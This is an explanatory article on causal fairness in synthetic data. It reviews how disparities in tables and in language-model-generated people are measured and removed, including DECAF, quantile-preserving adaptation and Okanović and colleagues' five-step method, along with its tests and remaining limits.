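The Gemma result is still only one of 270 estimated effects, some of which would cross zero by chance, and the interval at the last stage is too wide to show whether the reversal persists. The diabetes result is more secure. Once Qwen invented everything, the direct effect was also negative, at −1.8 points. When the three effects are added up, minority people in the real survey were about 3 points more likely than white people to have diabetes, but in Qwen's stories they were almost 10 points less likely. A hospital that tested software on such synthetic patients would be preparing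 for the wrong population. A test that looks only for insulting stereotypes would not find this reversal.

### How good is the baseline?

The "real world" in this comparison is a set of survey answers. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* (Johnson, 2014) reviews what such surveys miss. In one study, 5.5% of people in ordinary households reported weekly drug use, compared with 36.5% of those interviewed in places such as treatment centres, welfare agencies and the criminal justice system. Some studies found that members of minority groups were more likely to skip questions about drugs, though another found no difference. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Cannabis Use Following Legalization in US States*, which uses the same drug survey as Plečko, notes that the survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people who are not in shelters. It adds that having respondents enter their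 answers on a computer reduces concern about dishonest replies.

If these gaps affect the groups differently, the true figure could be quite different from −3.8. The gaps would have to be large to explain the whole difference between −3.8 and 4.3.

As in Mahajan's analysis of census data, the direct effect also depends on the choice of mediators. For income, Plečko included education, working hours and type of employer, but not occupation, so the 10.4 points include any difference that arises because women more often work in low-paid occupations. In the model's stories, too, an effect on income may run through a job that the story mentions but the analysis leaves out.

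### Cutting arrows in synthetic tables

One way to remove a disparity is to generate the data from a causal graph and cut the arrows that carry the disparity. Researchers first did this for tables. In van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues' *DECAF* (2021), a separate small network generates each column and takes as input only the columns that the graph lists as its causes. To cut an arrow, the program gives the network a value drawn at random in place of the real cause. The user can cut only the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome, cut every route between them, or cut every route except those that run through an attribute the user considers legitimate.

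Van Breugel and colleagues warn that a synthetic table can be fair "with respect to itself" and still do harm. If a program fills the race column at random, race predicts nothing in the table. But a lender's model trained on that table can still learn to use postcodes, which correlate with race among real borrowers. The right test is to train a classifier on the synthetic table and measure how fair its predictions are for real people.

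*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applies this test to nine generators. The table gives the results for diffusion models trained on census data, where the classifier predicts who has a high income. The gap is the difference between real groups in how often the classifier predicts a high income.

| Arrows cut | Gap in percentage points | AUC |
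|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 0.805 |
| Direct arrow only | 15.9 | 0.805 |
| All except through legitimate attributes | 3.9 | 0.622 |
| All | 2.5 | 0.493 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cutting every arrow nearly closed the gap, but only because the classifier could no longer tell who had a high income. On records of criminal defendants, cutting every arrow only reduced the gap from 21.8 to 13.7 points, although the AUC was again close to 0.5.

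### Fair stories in five steps

A language model has no separate network for education or salary, so there is no causal arrow inside it to remove. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) instead takes the facts from outside the model.

In their example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that mentions education, employment status and salary. Sex should have no direct effect on employment or salary, but differences that come through education may stay. This exception corresponds to business necessity in discrimination law.

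First, a language model reads the request and lists its variables. In a request about a 40-year-old woman, for example, sex and age are given, and education, employment and salary are requested. The researchers tested four models on this step, and the best scored 94.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and incorrect variables.

The program then uses census data to estimate how the needed facts are distributed among people like the one in the request. It finds similar people in the data and later draws one complete record from them, so that the salary, education and job are a combination found in real life.

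The next step is the causal diagram, which comes from a library of existing diagrams or from a language model's proposal. For the applicants, it corresponds to these equations:

education = f₁(sex, age, U₁)

employment = f₂(sex, age, education, U₂)

salary = f₃(sex, age, education, employment, U₃)

In the fourth step, the analyst chooses what to remove, and the program adjusts the survey data accordingly. In this example, it replaces "sex" with "male" in the equations for employment and salary, but not education. A woman's chances of getting a degree stay the same, but she is then employed and paid like a man with the same degree. If the analyst permitted no exceptions, the program would also put "male" into the education equation.

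Finally, the program draws one adjusted record and puts it into the prompt as a set of fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and the program checks that the facts are in it and prompts the model again if any are missing.

#### Keeping a person's rank

Nobody knows the functions f₁ to f₃, so the adjustment needs an assumption about individuals. The program uses a method from *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019), which keeps each person's rank within their group. Suppose a woman earns $52,000, more than 60% of women with the same age, education and employment status. If a man at the same rank among comparable men earns $61,000, her adjusted salary is $61,000.

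This is the same untestable assumption as a correlation of 1 in Silva's exam example. Plečko and Meinshausen show, however, that equality between groups does not depend on it. Even if the ranks are wrong, women's adjusted salaries as a group still have the distribution that the men's equations produce. This weaker guarantee may be enough for invented applicants, since no actual woman has a claim to a particular salary.

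The method's result depends on the choice of reference group. Okanović and colleagues used men and white people in their experiments, so the fair population is one in which everyone is treated as men or white people are now. Using women as the reference would also produce equality, but with lower salaries.

#### Which exceptions are possible

A route is exempt if it passes through at least one permitted variable. Permitting education therefore exempts the route from sex through education to salary and the route through education and then employment, but not the route through employment alone.

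Some exceptions need stronger assumptions than others. Sex affects education and education affects employment, so an analyst who permits employment must also permit education to guarantee that the data alone determine what to remove. To permit employment alone, the program needs the assumption about ranks for the result itself, not just for individual records.

### Asking for the cause instead of the effect

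People can also give a language model the effects and ask for the cause. The analyst might describe a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and ask the model to fill in the applicant's sex. Plečko's measurement does not cover such requests, which reverse the causal order, but the removal method does.

Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 30% of the men but only 15% of the women earn more than $100,000. A third of these high earners are women, so an accurate model would make a third of the high earners in its stories women. The program adjusts the population before it looks up who has the given salary. If it removes every effect of sex, 30% of each group earn more than $100,000, and half of the high earners in the stories are women.

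Requests that supply some of the effects and ask for the rest are harder to handle. Suppose the analyst enters a real woman's education and asks for a salary with every effect of sex removed. Her education may already reflect that she is a woman, so adding an adjusted salary would give a record that belongs to neither the real population nor the adjusted one. Okanović and colleagues suggest overwriting the education too, which solves the problem but discards part of what the analyst entered.

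### What the guarantee covers

The researchers prove that once the program has removed every effect of sex, the generated facts have the same distribution for women and men of the same age. The answer to a request for the person's sex then depends only on the age in the profile.

Even if the stories show equal salaries for women and men of the same age, salaries can still differ overall when the women in the requests are older than the men. To prevent this, the analyst has to supply the same ages for both sexes or have the program remove the spurious effect as well. The program can remove that effect only for all the confounders together, so an analyst cannot remove the influence of region while keeping that of age.

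The proof concerns the adjusted population, given a correct causal diagram, and says nothing about the wording of the stories.

### Tests on four models

Okanović and colleagues tried the method on four open-weight models with 4 to 31 billion parameters. They used the same three surveys as Plečko and an artificial population built from their own equations. In the main tests, the program generated whole people, and another language model extracted the facts from the stories.

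The first test was whether the stories could reproduce the real disparities with nothing removed. For Llama 3 8B, the disparity in final outcomes such as salary or diabetes was off by an average of 4.1 points with a plain prompt and 0.6 points with the new method. Putting the correct probabilities in the prompt increased this model's error to 12.4 points, although it helped some of the other models. Evidently, a model can't be relied on to draw from probabilities stated in its prompt.

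The next table shows the results when the program removed all effects. The figures are average absolute values for the final outcomes, in percentage points.

| Effect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Spurious | 2.98 | 0.07 |
| Total disparity | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The 95% confidence interval for the total disparity included zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered five outcomes and four models. The estimates themselves are small, so the intervals do not include zero just because they are wide. All three parts of the disparity shrank too, which means the totals are not small merely because opposite effects cancel out. The researchers generated the stories only once, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

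Removal worked less well when the effect of education was allowed to remain. In the artificial population, the total difference in low salaries between women and men was 9.27 points. With education permitted and everything else targeted for removal, 4.15 points remained. Some of this is supposed to remain, but the researchers do not separate the permitted part from any failure. The removal may have partly failed, because when they tried to remove only the direct effect, which the exception for education does not protect, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained.

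The four models agreed because they all received facts from the same adjusted population and copied them faithfully, so their agreement is not evidence that the method makes different models fair. In the stories written without any removal, the fact found by the reading model matched the one in the prompt in 98.7 to 99.99% of cases. The tests mainly show that the program adjusts the data properly and that language models can follow instructions. The models' own mechanisms, which Plečko had measured, do not affect which facts are chosen. The method leaves those mechanisms unchanged, so the same model will produce its old disparities when someone uses it without the program.

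### What the record leaves open

One of the generated stories is about Martha, who is between 60 and 74, has some college education, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. The program had set all of this in advance. The model added that she gardens in her small suburban backyard and works as a library assistant, "a role that brings her great joy".

If stories about men with the same record showed them repairing cars and resenting their low pay, the method would not prevent this and the tests would not detect it. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that stories can still contain stereotypes after the measured effects are gone. An auditor could look for them with a swap test, keeping the record fixed, changing only the sex and comparing the stories, as in the study of names in ChatGPT.

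Adding more variables to the record would leave the model less to invent, but each variable requires survey data. A census can supply salaries and working hours, but hardly anyone has representative data on how much part-time librarians enjoy their work. The method also works much better for requests for invented people than for requests for advice. When Mary asks for five ECE projects, there is no population of correct answers to draw a fair one from.

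The causal diagram is the other weak point. The researchers tested whether language models could propose a diagram from the variable names alone, and compared the results with 12 diagrams that people had drawn or checked. ChatGPT 6 Astra reproduced the whole diagram in 85% of attempts, Gemma 4 31B in 60% and Llama 3 8B in 12%. Astra's mistakes were mostly reasonable alternatives. For the census data, it put type of employer before working hours, on the grounds that employers set the hours. The reference diagram has the opposite order, because people who can work only certain hours may choose their employer accordingly. An analyst who permits differences due to working hours would remove different parts of the disparity under the two diagrams, and cannot tell from the variable names which diagram is right.

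### Images

Neither method has an obvious counterpart for pictures, because a picture shows so little of a person's education or income. A language model can find a salary stated in a story, but a model estimating a salary from a portrait would have to rely on clothes, skin or surroundings, so its own stereotypes would affect the measurement.

The removal method would have the same problem. A program could draw an adjusted record and prompt an image generator for a 40-year-old woman with a degree and a salary of $61,000. The generator would still have to fill in her clothes, her expression and the room behind her, which the record doesn't specify.
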